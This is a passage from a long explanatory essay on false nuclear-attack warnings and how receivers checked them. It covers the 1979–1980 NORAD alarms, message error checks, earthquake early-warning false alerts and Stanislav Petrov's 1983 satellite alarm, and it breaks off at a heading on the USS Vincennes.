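The command posts had three clues that the data were wrong: the sensors showed no missiles, the sequence of numbers was illogical, and the displays differed. The sensors were the strongest clue. Brown wrote that their indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. The sequence was implausible because the count at SAC on 3 June rose from 2 to 200 in 18 seconds, and the 220 missiles that had supposedly landed had done no damage.

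Differences between the displays were good evidence of a fault in the messages, because all the posts were supposed to receive the same analysis from NORAD. If the multiplexer had put the same wrong number into every message, this clue would have been missing.

On 3 June, SAC's bomber and tanker crews still started their engines, as did the crews of aircraft that would command SAC's forces after an attack. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because someone had called a threat assessment conference, and it stayed up for several hours, according to the National Security Archive. Wright says missile launch crews were told to stand by, and the New York Times reported at the time that missile crews had gone on higher alert. Neither Brown's memo nor the fact sheet mentions this, so it is less certain than the aircraft movements.

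Hart and Goldwater also worried about missing a real attack. They noticed an "air of confusion" after the officers had decided the data were false, and asked whether the same crews could have handled an attack that began with stray data. An enemy who could corrupt the messages might exploit this by sending obvious errors first. Brown had a similar concern, and told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real one.

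### Detecting a changed message with parity and CRC

A sender can add a few check bits to each message so that the receiving machine can detect changes. The simplest check is a parity bit, which the sender sets so that the total number of 1s is even. If one bit changes on the way, the total becomes odd and the receiving machine can reject the message. If two bits change, the total is still even and the machine does not detect the error.

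A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) detects more kinds of error. The sender treats the message as one long binary number, adds some zeros to the end and divides it by an agreed number, without carrying or borrowing. The remainder is the CRC. The receiving machine repeats the division and compares its remainder with the CRC in the message.

The table applies both checks to a missile count of four binary-coded decimal digits. The parity bit covers the whole count, and the CRC is the three-bit remainder after division by 1011.

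| Count | Bits changed from 0000 | Parity bit | CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| 0002 | 1 | 1 | 110 |
| 0200 | 1 | 1 | 111 |
| 0220 | 2 | 0 | 101 |
| 2020 | 2 | 0 | 110 |
| 2022 | 3 | 1 | 000 |

Suppose the sender computes the parity bit and CRC for a count of 0000, and the count then changes to 2020. The parity bit still matches, but the receiving machine calculates a CRC of 110 instead of 000 and rejects the message. This short CRC would miss a change to 2022, which the parity bit would catch. Together, the two checks would detect any change of one or more of the four zeros to 2s. Real systems use longer CRCs. A 16-bit CRC would miss only about 1 in 65,000 random corruptions.

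A check can detect a fault only if it is computed before the fault occurs. If NORAD's main computer had computed the CRC for 0000 and sent it with the count, SAC's machine could have detected the 2s that the multiplexer inserted later. But if the multiplexer had computed the CRC after changing the count to 2020, it would have sent a CRC of 110, and SAC's machine would have calculated the same value and accepted the wrong count. A check that covers only the telephone line has this weakness, because the message may already be corrupted when it enters the line.

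An end-to-end check also protects against the opposite error. If a faulty chip turned 2s into 0s, a real warning of 200 missiles could reach SAC as a filler message, and nothing on the display would look wrong. But the check can't detect a mistake in the original result, so the simulated attack of November 1979 would have passed with a correct CRC.

### The repairs and what GAO found in 1985

NORAD first switched from the faulty equipment to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, although it lost some displays for assessing an attack in detail. The command posts also kept special telephone circuits open continuously so that officers could quickly identify a false display. These were sensible temporary measures because neither depended on finding the bad chip.

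Odom wanted people from outside the military to investigate. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he told Brzezinski that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and SAC could not be left to review the problems alone, and that an in-house review by Brown would not convince critics. Brown had already organised a task force of outside computer specialists. The task force reviewed the system at NORAD on 11 and 12 June, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980).

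The lasting repairs changed how NORAD built and sent messages. Engineers added parity and CRC checks with help from Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a company that had built early computer networks. New programs tracked each message as it was prepared to make sure the output matched the input. NORAD also got a display of what it was sending to the other posts and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out.

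The filler message also changed to a format that reported only the state of the link. It had no space for missile counts, so a changed digit could no longer create a false report of an attack. But because the old filler messages looked like real warnings, each one had also shown that the link could carry a warning. With the new format, engineers would need to test real warning messages separately.

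SAC's instructions also changed. Its duty officer previously had to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first. This rule would probably have prevented both engine starts in June, since the direct feeds showed nothing. It could also delay the response to a real attack, though probably not by much if the officer had both displays in front of him.

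Better checks could not eliminate errors, and Brown warned Carter in July that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert. An audit of more than 400 circuits had found and corrected wiring errors, so the chip was not the only defect. Five years later, GAO's testimony *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported that NORAD had addressed the causes of the earlier false events but that false events continued. Parts of the system were becoming obsolete, and modern computers would not be ready until 1992 at the earliest.

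The auditors also found that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. Two command posts' displays could therefore differ even when everything was working, which made such a difference, one of the clues in June 1980, weaker evidence of a corrupted message.

### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these false alarms, in which Brzezinski is woken by a telephone call at three in the morning, comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former member of Carter's National Security Council staff. The National Security Archive quotes it. In Gates's version, Odom called Brzezinski to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski intended to telephone Carter, Odom called a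 third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches.

Writers disagree about the date of the call. The Archive's 2012 account gives 9 November 1979, while Wright gives 3 June 1980. Kimball also gives June, but a nearly identical article, Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), gives November. Brzezinski himself said in a 2013 interview that it was 19 November 1979, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*. That date matches none of the documented alarms.

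The hour fits June much better, since the June alarm began just before half past two in the morning and the November one shortly before nine. Odom was also on the June conference call, which he described as "eerie" in a note quoted by the National Security Archive. Gates's figure of 2,200 missiles is closer to the 2020 on SAC's display than to the 1,400 that the Archive gives for November, although the faulty chip could not have produced Gates's other figure, 250. However, Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits the November alarm instead.

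It isn't certain that the call happened as Gates described it. It does not appear in Brown's memo, the fact sheet or Odom's memo to Brzezinski on 6 June, even though Odom's memo compares that day's alarm with the one three days earlier. Odom would also have had only about eight minutes to make all three calls if he learned of the alarm through the threat assessment conference, and NORAD had already said the information was false.

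People may have merged several events in memory, including Odom's four o'clock call of October 1979. The most likely date for a call to Brzezinski is 3 June 1980, but the claim that he was a minute from telephoning the president comes from recollections many years later.

### The silence of 24 November 1961

On the night of 24 November 1961, SAC's headquarters simultaneously lost contact with NORAD and the BMEWS radar at Thule. SAC's several lines were supposed to follow separate routes, so it seemed very unlikely that they had all failed by accident. An attack on the warning system would have explained the loss of contact, and SAC ordered its alert crews to prepare for take-off.

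In the usual account, SAC radioed a B-52 flying near Thule, and its crew confirmed that the station had not been attacked. Investigators later found that all the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a single failure had cut them off. In many versions, the cause was an overheated motor.

This case is less well documented than the alarms of 1980. Some retellings mistakenly list the English BMEWS site, which was not yet open, among those that fell silent. The National Security Archive's 2012 history of false warnings does not mention the incident. The shared relay station is central to the story, and the details of the motor and the bomber are less certain.

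Sharing a relay station made SAC's lines much more likely to fail together. If SAC had three independent lines, each out of service for one minute in every 1,000, all three would be out together for one minute in a billion, or about one minute every 1,900 years. But if they shared a relay that was out for one minute in a million, SAC would lose all three for about one minute every two years. An officer who believed the lines were independent would treat losing all three as about 1,000 times stronger evidence of an attack than it was.

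Filler messages cannot solve this problem, because the receiver can tell from them that a link has stopped working but not why. The receiver needs another way to reach the same place, such as a radio link that does not pass through the same building. Engineers also have to trace the physical route of every line, because lines with different telephone companies or circuit numbers may still share a cable, a power supply or a relay station.

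## What a receiver checks in the minutes available

No single check would have exposed every error described so far, so a receiver needs several. It makes sense to start with the evidence already on the screens, then telephone other people, and finally consider what the other country might intend. Some of these steps can happen in parallel, as in the NORAD routine that Richard Cammarota, an Air Force officer, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1985. When a sensor reported a launch, NORAD's command director immediately contacted sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened a conference with NORAD and SAC. The director then told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America.

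### The checks in order

The times below are rough estimates, based where possible on the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

| Check | Time it takes | Errors it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the processed feed with the direct feeds | Up to a minute | A misled sensor, a misidentified object, or test data that enter at the sensor |
| Call the sensor site | A minute or two | A mistake by the site's own crew |
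| Ask other command posts what they see | A minute or two | A fault in data that all the posts share |
| Compare the pattern with a plausible attack | Seconds, once the pattern has developed | A realistic simulation |
| Consider the political context | Seconds | An accidental or unauthorised launch |
| State a confidence level | Seconds | Any error, since this only passes on a judgement |
| Record the doubt | None before the decision | Any error in the present alarm |

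Comparing the feeds comes first because the officer may have both displays in view. After the June 1980 alarms, SAC required this comparison under most conditions before its duty officer could alert the bomber and tanker crews. Hart and Goldwater called the requirement an interim change and did not list the exceptions.

The new rule gave less protection against a false report of intercontinental missiles. SAC had no direct feed from the BMEWS radars, so if its display showed missiles supposedly detected by those radars, the officer could check only the satellites. Radars also detect a missile later than satellites do, so at first he had to treat a blank radar display as weak evidence against an attack.

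A receiver who calls the sensor site can learn facts that are not in the data, such as whether a test or repair is in progress. A Pave Paws operator also reported how much confidence to place in the radar's warning. But the call does not help if the site's crew made the mistake, as at Moorestown in 1962, when the operators reported a test target as a missile.

A receiver learns more from checking with other command posts when their displays disagree, as they did in June 1980. In November 1979, the displays agreed only because they all showed the same false data.

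The simulated attack of 1979 would also have passed a check of its pattern. Wright says there was "no mistaking the signatures" of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. The check works better when the apparent attack makes no military sense. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov apparently doubted a warning of only five missiles for this reason. However, an enemy might begin with a small strike to blind the radars.

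The receiver should check political context late because it cannot show whether a sensor or computer has made an error. It affects how likely an attack is before any warning arrives, and so how much other evidence the receiver should want. It can also mislead, since a surprise attack might come in calm times and a false alarm might come in a crisis.

The receiver then has to tell others what they are sure of and how sure they are. GAO noted that NORAD sent confidence assessments with its warnings. Listeners can misunderstand these assessments, as happened with NORAD's "high confidence" in October 1979. Separate statements about whether the sensor is working, what the object is and where it is going would avoid this confusion.

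The last step, recording the doubt, helps with the next alarm. SAC's display showed the same false count of 2020 missiles on 28 May and 3 June 1980. An officer with a note of the first count at hand would have had a strong reason to suspect the equipment.

### The three conference levels

The checks took place during a series of telephone conferences. The table follows Hart and Goldwater's description and uses Cammarota's account of who opened the first conference.

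| Conference | Who calls it | Who joins | What it sets in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | The Pentagon's command center | Duty officers at the command posts | An assessment by NORAD's commander |
| Threat assessment | Follows if NORAD's commander sees a possible threat | Senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | First steps to protect forces, such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off |
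| Missile attack | Follows if the threat persists | All senior personnel, including the president | Consultation with the president |

Podvig infers in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that, in practice, any command post could start a conference. On 3 June 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference himself, although NORAD's commander had not reported a possible threat.

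SAC's duty officer could alert bomber crews without waiting for a conference, so the missile display conference could not prevent the first military response, but it could help to end it.

Cammarota wrote that nobody took significant action on a satellite report until another source confirmed it, except when a single source gave early and substantial evidence. This is a large exception, because a single source would report the most missiles in a mass attack. A convincing false report could also meet this condition.

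Recognising an error also took much less time than closing the incident. Cammarota said other sources had proved the 1980 signals false within a minute or two, but on 3 June the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. If the BMEWS radars had really detected missiles when SAC's display first showed them, the missiles would probably have landed before the conference began.

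NORAD gave a formal "no" three minutes before the conference ended. Podvig could not tell how this differed from its earlier assurances that there was no attack. The duty officers may have needed specific wording before they could end the conference, though no account confirms this.

### Reversible steps and how they look from outside

While still checking, a receiver can take a protective step that is reversible if the warning proves false. The standard example is starting a bomber's engines. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice because aircraft would have very few minutes to escape an attack, and senior leaders would still have to make many more decisions before a bomber left on a nuclear mission. On 3 June, SAC's crews at first shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft, so they could have restarted quickly.

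In a 1980 memo that Time later quoted, Defense Secretary Brown assured President Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. His assurance covered only American actions. Soviet officers might have seen the American preparations without knowing about the false alarm, and raised their own readiness. If American intelligence had then detected the Soviet response, that response could have seemed to confirm the original warning.

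This may be why official judgements of the danger sound so different. GAO wrote that the false messages of 1979 and 1980 "nearly caused an international crisis", while Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to unleashing nuclear war in June. Both could be true, because the Soviets might first have responded to an alert with an alert of their own. No public evidence shows that they did so in June 1980.

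The hazard depends on the step. Podvig accepts that starting engines had little potential to escalate on its own. A take-off is more visible and takes longer to undo. Automatic actions add to the hazard because they can go ahead after the reason for them has gone, as when Pacific Command's airborne command post took off on 3 June.

People may also be slow to reverse a step. On 6 June, SAC stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the missile display conference ended. Podvig finds the delay hard to justify, but false missile counts continued for ten of those minutes, so SAC seems to have waited until its display stopped changing. Waiting reduced the risk of missing an attack but showed less caution about alarming the other side.

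### Whether a checklist can cover every case

Hart and Goldwater asked whether anyone could write a checklist for every possible scenario, and whether training gave officers the right balance between following a list and using their judgement. They left both questions open. When they reported, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was studying weaknesses in the warning system's displays and procedures.

They argued for checklists because a real attack would put officers under extreme pressure, so someone needed to think out the procedures beforehand. A list makes a tired crew less likely to forget a check and gives different shifts the same routine. It can also protect a junior officer who doubts a warning. The Russian radar crews of 1995, who feared a reprimand for a false alarm, might have found it easier to report their doubts if their instructions had required them to.

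Podvig argues that procedure prolonged the June 1980 alarms after the officers knew they were false. He thinks the missile display conferences on both days and the threat assessment conference on 3 June should not have happened. The checklist apparently had no option for an officer who did not trust the display and could not explain its behaviour, and the officers did not feel able to improvise one.

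He is persuasive about the second conference on 3 June, but less so about the first. Different posts were seeing different numbers, and a short call among duty officers was a reasonable way to find out why. The officers stopped sooner on 6 June, perhaps because they had seen the same fault three days earlier.

The assumptions about a Soviet attack that shape a checklist also bias the judgement of the officers who use it. SAC's remedy in 1980 was a better procedure that made the feed comparison compulsory.

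A checklist could also tell officers when to end an alarm, for example when the direct feeds show no attack, the relevant sensors are working and cover the right area, and enough time has passed for them to detect an attack. Checking that the sensors work is essential, because an enemy might disable them and send obviously false data at the same time. No list will cover every case, but it can still tell officers what to do when the evidence matches none of the cases listed.

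### Earthquake warnings, where nobody has time to check

An earthquake early warning system detects the first, weaker waves near the source and sends an alert before the stronger waves reach people farther away. The stronger waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres per second, so if a person spent ten seconds checking each alert, the waves would cover another 35 kilometres and people in that area would lose their warning. ABC7 News' *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) reports that ShakeAlert, the US west coast system, can send its first alert after about one second of data.

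Software therefore has to do the checking. The software failed on 4 December 2025, when ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones sounded an alarm as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, more than 200 miles from the supposed source. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED it was the first "through and through" false alert to start with something in the field.

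The US Geological Survey (USGS), which operates ShakeAlert, reported the following month that the software had misread data from five seismometers as one earthquake (*New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery*, 2026). Three seismometers gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres malfunctioned. A fourth was faulty, and the fifth had picked up local noise in a city.

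Three of the five stations' readings came from a common-cause failure, so the agreement among the stations was weaker evidence than it looked. USGS said the software's safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient". SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) cites an earlier explanation from the director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, who suspected a faulty power system at one station. A power fault could have disrupted communications, but USGS's preliminary account does not mention one.

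Japan's earthquake warning system has made a different error, treating two real earthquakes as one. At about 11:02 a.m. on 5 January 2018, a magnitude 4.4 earthquake struck off Ibaraki, north-east of Tokyo, while a magnitude 3.9 earthquake struck Toyama, on the other side of the country. From its fourth report onwards, the software combined the Ibaraki location with the strength of the shaking from Toyama, according to a notice the Japan Meteorological Agency issued that day, *平成30年1月5日11時02分頃に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2018).

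Shaking weakens with distance, so strong shaking far from the source implies a large earthquake. In one standard Japanese formula, the magnitude estimate increases by 1.73 times the base-10 logarithm of the distance. If software uses a distance of 350 kilometres for a reading taken 20 kilometres away, the estimate rises by about 2. The real error was similar in size, with the agency estimating a magnitude of 6.4, according to The Japan Times (2018).

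The software made a related mistake on 30 July 2020, when a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near the remote island of Torishima. It placed the earthquake much closer to Tokyo, south of the Boso peninsula, then estimated a magnitude of 7.3 using data from a station more than 800 kilometres from that false location. The Japan Meteorological Agency warned 15 prefectures, but nobody recorded even the lowest level of shaking on Japan's intensity scale. The agency's *緊急地震速報の緊急的な改善策の実施について* (2020) announced the fix, which was to calculate magnitude only from stations within 700 kilometres of the estimated source.

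This limit would have excluded the station that caused the 2020 error but would not have prevented the 2018 error, because Toyama and Ibaraki are much less than 700 kilometres apart. Hayashimoto (2020), in *2020 年の緊急地震速報発表状況について*, traced both false warnings to the step that decides whether two readings come from the same earthquake.

Engineers can also run several methods of analysis at once. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026) describes two programs that analyse seismometer data and a third that uses geodetic data, which measure how far the ground has moved. The third is a more independent check, because false seismometer data could cause errors in both of the others. But ground movement is easiest to measure in large earthquakes, so the third program is less useful for moderate ones.

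Adding methods does not remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. Japan added a method that predicts shaking from what nearby stations are already recording. It led to fewer underestimates but more overestimates near the source, according to a review in the Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報評価・改善検討会技術部会（第９回）の報告* (2019).

More errors are acceptable in an earthquake warning system than in a missile warning system because earthquakes are common and the response does little harm. Hayashimoto counted 17 public earthquake warnings in Japan in 2020. After a false alarm, people who took cover can resume what they were doing, and no other country has a reason to respond.

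People still write the rules beforehand and cancel mistaken alerts afterwards. USGS quickly cancelled the Nevada alert, but phones had already sounded. The preparation can also go wrong, as in October 2023, when a time-zone mix-up sent a ShakeAlert drill to phones around the Bay Area at 3:19 a.m., seven hours early.

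## The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. American officers in 1979 and 1980 could compare several kinds of sensor, but Petrov had to rely mostly on what he knew about one new system and on his idea of how a real attack would begin.

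### The Oko satellites and their view of the missile fields

Soviet ground radars could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, giving leaders up to 15 minutes to respond. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the Soviet Union built the Oko satellites (named after a Russian word for eye) to detect launches directly and extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes.

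Each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit and circled the Earth twice a day. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) gives the highest point as about 39,700 kilometres and the lowest as about 600. Forden and colleagues gave 32,000 and 1,200 kilometres, but a satellite on that path would complete an orbit in less than ten hours instead of twelve, so Podvig's figures are more likely to be right.

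Each satellite could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day, so the system needed at least four for continuous coverage. Its designers planned for nine, partly to reduce the chance that sunlight would blind every satellite in position at once. Forden and colleagues wrote that all nine were in orbit by the night of the alarm, but the launch dates and estimated lifetimes in Podvig's list suggest there were seven.

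Oko satellites viewed the missile fields at the edge of the Earth's disc. This angle had two advantages. A rising missile soon appeared against black space instead of sunlit ground, and the long path through the air absorbed much of the sunlight reflected from the surface. But the same air also hid the missile at first. Forden and colleagues believe the satellites measured infrared at a wavelength of 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. A satellite could not detect a missile below about 10 to 15 kilometres at 2.7 micrometres, or below about 30 to 40 kilometres at 4.3 micrometres.

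Western analysts usually attributed the grazing view to Soviet sensors not being good enough to look straight down. Podvig accepted this as one reason but added others. A geostationary satellite placed to look down on the United States would have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet territory. Soviet planners also wanted the system mainly to detect a large attack from the American missile fields, and did not require it to detect isolated launches.

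### How sunlight may have caused the alarm

The usual explanation of the alarm is a reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, who called it a guess. In their account, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was high above northern Europe and had a view of Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American field of intercontinental missiles. The satellite, Malmstrom and the sun would have been in a straight line, in that order. If there were high clouds over the base, the air would have only slightly dimmed the sunlight they reflected.

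Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one satellite. Near the equinox, however, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected sunlight straight at the satellite. The satellite would then have received far more light than its designers expected, and the computer would have reported one launch after another as different clouds reflected the sun. The grazing view, which was meant to reduce false alarms, made this kind of reflection possible.

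The alignment can't have been as exact as this description suggests. Just after midnight in Moscow is early afternoon in Montana, when the late September sun is about 35 to 40 degrees above the horizon. By Podvig's figures, a satellite could see a missile against space only if the satellite was within about 12 degrees of the horizon, as seen from the missile. For the sun, missile and satellite to form a straight line, the sun would have had to be close to the opposite horizon. Sloping cloud tops might still have reflected sunlight towards the satellite, but that is a further guess.

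There is little other support for the explanation. Podvig wrote that the alarm was later attributed to software that could not handle reflections, but this is not independent confirmation, because he cited Forden's analysis and had co-written the 2000 article. The broadcaster RFE/RL also reported that a program for filtering out reflections had failed. One semi-official Russian history dates the episode to July 1983, about two months before the equinox, although Podvig suspects the date is a mistake. Sunlight on clouds is still the most likely cause, but outsiders would need the satellite's recorded data to confirm it.

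### What Petrov saw and reported

Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a control centre about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow used only to run the warning satellites. His task was to validate any launch they reported, so that the warning could go to the main early-warning command centre. Much of the public account of that night comes from interviews he gave years later.

In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled a siren and a large red screen showing the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

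He had three sources of evidence:

| Source | What it showed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Oko computer | Up to five launches, with the highest reliability | Its checks probably all used data from the same satellite |
| Operators watching for missiles | No missiles | Their pictures probably came from that satellite too |
| Ground radars | No missiles | They could not see a missile during roughly the first half of its flight |

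The second group, which the BBC called "satellite radar operators", was probably watching the wide-angle visible and infrared pictures that, according to Podvig, served as an auxiliary channel. The satellites carried telescopes, not radars. Petrov's instructions were to treat these operators as a support service and base his decision on the computer.

Accounts differ on what he did next. Forden and colleagues wrote that he "took no action". The BBC article first says that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but later says that he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Both descriptions can be partly right, because he could refuse to confirm an attack and still report that the system had failed. The call was important because, if the computer had already sent its warning up the chain, his silence would have left his superiors with no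 reason to doubt it.

Petrov said he realised 23 minutes later that nothing had happened, and that in a real attack he would have known by then.

### How good were his reasons?

Shipler (2022) quotes Petrov's best-known reason from an interview with the Washington Post: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". This was probably also his strongest reason, because a surprise attack with five missiles would have left most Soviet forces able to retaliate. The purpose of the Oko system also supports his reasoning, since it was not designed to detect a handful of launches reliably.

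The low number of launches was weaker evidence of a false alarm in the first few minutes, however, because a large attack could also have appeared on the screen as one launch, then two, then five. The evidence became stronger as time passed and the count stopped rising.

Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new. The military had formally accepted it only in 1982, and Podvig's history gives good grounds for doubting its reliability. Only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. In 1983, a satellite launched in April stopped working in August, and another launched in July never reached its working orbit. The system's software problems were a better reason to suspect a false alarm, because a broken satellite usually leaves a gap in coverage rather than reporting missiles that aren't there.

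He was also suspicious of how clear the alert was. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure one could do so under the circumstances. Passing many checks would normally make a report more believable, but if the checks all used the same data, one bright reflection could satisfy many of them at once, a common-cause failure. His suspicion was reasonable if he knew that real launches rarely produced such a clean result.

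Petrov's remaining reason for doubting the alarm was that nothing had confirmed it. The blank radar screens were weak evidence at first. The operators' report that they saw no rocket flame was more useful because it was available immediately and may have been based partly on visible light instead of infrared. But it was daytime in Montana, so a flame would have been harder to see than at night.

Petrov was still unsure. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had been "only 50/50". If he meant this literally, he reported a malfunction while thinking an attack was just as likely. That could still have been the right choice if wrongly confirming an attack would have done more harm than wrongly reporting a malfunction. But by reporting only a malfunction, he did not tell his superiors how unsure he was. They might have wanted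 to know this so that they could ask the radar crews to watch for missiles.

### Would he have dismissed a small real attack?

Petrov's reasoning would have failed if the United States had really launched five missiles. The count would still have been low, the system would still have been new, and the radars would have shown nothing for about the first 15 minutes. He would probably still have reported a false alarm unless the operators had seen the missiles.

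This weakness was more serious if a larger share of real attacks would have been small. Suppose that 5 percent of real attacks would show no more than five missiles after several minutes, compared with 95 percent of false alarms. A count of five would then divide the odds of an attack by 19. If half of all real attacks were that small, the same count would cut the odds only by about half.

There were some reasons to expect a small attack. An enemy might have fired a few missiles first to blind the radars or kill the leadership, and an accidental or unauthorised launch could also have been small. Interviewed in Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse*, General Ivan Yesin, who served on the staff of the Soviet missile forces, described the fear that American Pershing II missiles in Europe could reach Moscow in six to eight minutes and destroy the leadership. But the United States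 had not yet deployed these missiles in September 1983, and an attack with them would not have looked like five launches from Montana.

A wrong dismissal could also have been corrected. If the five missiles had been real, the radars would probably have detected them up to 15 minutes before impact, and most Soviet forces would have survived even if the missiles had hit Moscow. If Petrov had wrongly confirmed an attack, the radars could have exposed that error too, but only if Soviet leaders had waited for the radar readings.

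### Did his call prevent a nuclear war?

Many people credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The BBC wrote that Soviet protocol called for a nuclear response to a nuclear attack, and that retaliation would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Petrov said nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack. Relations were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September. Forden and colleagues write that Soviet leaders also worried that Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise planned for that autumn, was cover for an invasion.

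The time pressure on Soviet leaders also supports this view. Yesin said that in exercises the leaders needed at least three or four minutes to decide on a launch, and that missile officers feared the general secretary would take too long. Bruce Blair argued that if leaders had been told an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes, they would have decided to retaliate.

All of this assumes that the Soviet Union was prepared to launch on warning, but Podvig argued in 2022 that it was not. In his account, Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with their surviving missiles. During the 1980s they were also preparing to launch while an attack was in progress, but even then they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. An alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command, which would have made the forces ready to retaliate without launching anything.

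Podvig also thinks Petrov had less control over the warning than the popular story suggests. He says the computer sent such alarms up the chain automatically, especially if it reported more than one launch. Above Petrov's centre were the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and only the top level could have decided to act. Podvig, Forden and Postol were more cautious in 2000, calling the automatic warning possible because Petrov's account suggested that the General Staff had been calling him for information.

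The design of the warning system fits Podvig's argument. The Soviet Union accepted large gaps in coverage, including the oceans from which American submarines could fire. That would be strange if it relied on launching before any missile landed. Yesin also gave the argument some support when he said in an interview that Soviet forces would have struck back, though less effectively, even if the leaders had decided too late. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that nobody could have decided to use nuclear weapons based on data from a single system, but the mission had an obvious motive to say so.

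Other evidence gives less support to Podvig's view. He wrote in his own 2002 history that the 1972 plan to combine satellites and radars was meant to provide the capability needed for launch on warning. Forden and colleagues reported that some Western analysts believed Russian doctrine allowed a launch against a less-than-massive attack, and they found it unclear who had the authority to launch in 1983. Even if the procedure was to wait, frightened leaders might not have followed it.

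Podvig is probably right that a confirmed report of five missiles would not have led directly to a launch. He goes too far when he says senior officers would certainly have recognised the alarm as false. They would have had little reason to overrule the centre that ran the satellites, at least until the radars could show that no missiles were coming. A confirmation from Petrov might also have led to the preliminary command, and the United States could have seen the resulting preparations as a threat.

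Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack or said nothing, and praises Petrov for insisting that the alarm was false. It is unclear how far the warning travelled that night and how the officers above Petrov interpreted it. Yesin admitted he could only speculate about how the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would have responded to a warning of attack.

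### What happened to Petrov and the satellites

After Petrov was questioned intensely, his superiors at first praised him and, he said, promised him a reward, according to RFE/RL. He never received it. They later reprimanded him over paperwork and moved him to another post. He told the BBC that the reprimand was for logbook mistakes, not for his decision, and that he kept silent about the alarm for ten years.

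Petrov believed the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the system had gone into service too early. This is plausible, because the alarm embarrassed senior officers and scientists, but it is only his account. According to the Russian history that dates the alarm to July, the defence minister also spoke sternly to the system's chief designer, so the operators may not have taken all the blame.

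Engineers changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. They had plenty of data because Soviet satellites sent nearly all their raw measurements to the ground, while American ones removed most of the natural background on board. Forden and colleagues wrote that by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of records of natural phenomena that it could use to design better satellites.

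The Soviet Union also added a satellite with a different viewing angle, Cosmos 1546, which reached its position over the Atlantic in May 1984. It was geostationary, so it could watch the missile fields continuously. Forden and colleagues thought that at least one of the two views would now always be free of reflections. Podvig was less confident, noting that sunlight and reflections could also blind the new satellite. Cosmos 1546 was the same type of satellite as the others and also measured infrared, so the pair did not provide dual phenomenology.

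The alarm may not have been the main reason for this addition. The Soviet Union had registered geostationary positions for warning satellites in 1981 and planned to start using some of them in 1982. But it had intended them for a more advanced satellite, so the alarm could have encouraged it to launch an older model first. The position was empty from December 1986 to December 1987, so the backup was not continuous.

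The more advanced type first flew in 1991 and could reportedly detect a missile against the Earth's surface. A satellite with this ability can watch the oceans as well as the missile fields, but it also has more sunlit cloud in view, so its software has more reflections to reject. Podvig told Shipler in 2022 that Russia's newest warning satellites, called Tundra, "appear" to be able to detect missiles against the Earth's surface, but he and Postol disagreed about the state of Russia's satellite technology.

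## When receivers passed an error on or dismissed a true warning

Petrov was right to doubt his computer, but other receivers have believed a false warning or explained away a true one, and people died as a result. The best evidence comes from air defence, where a crew may have only minutes or seconds to identify an aircraft before destroying it. In one case, investigators could compare what the crew reported with what the crew's equipment had recorded.

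### USS Vincennes and the climbing airliner, 3 July 1988

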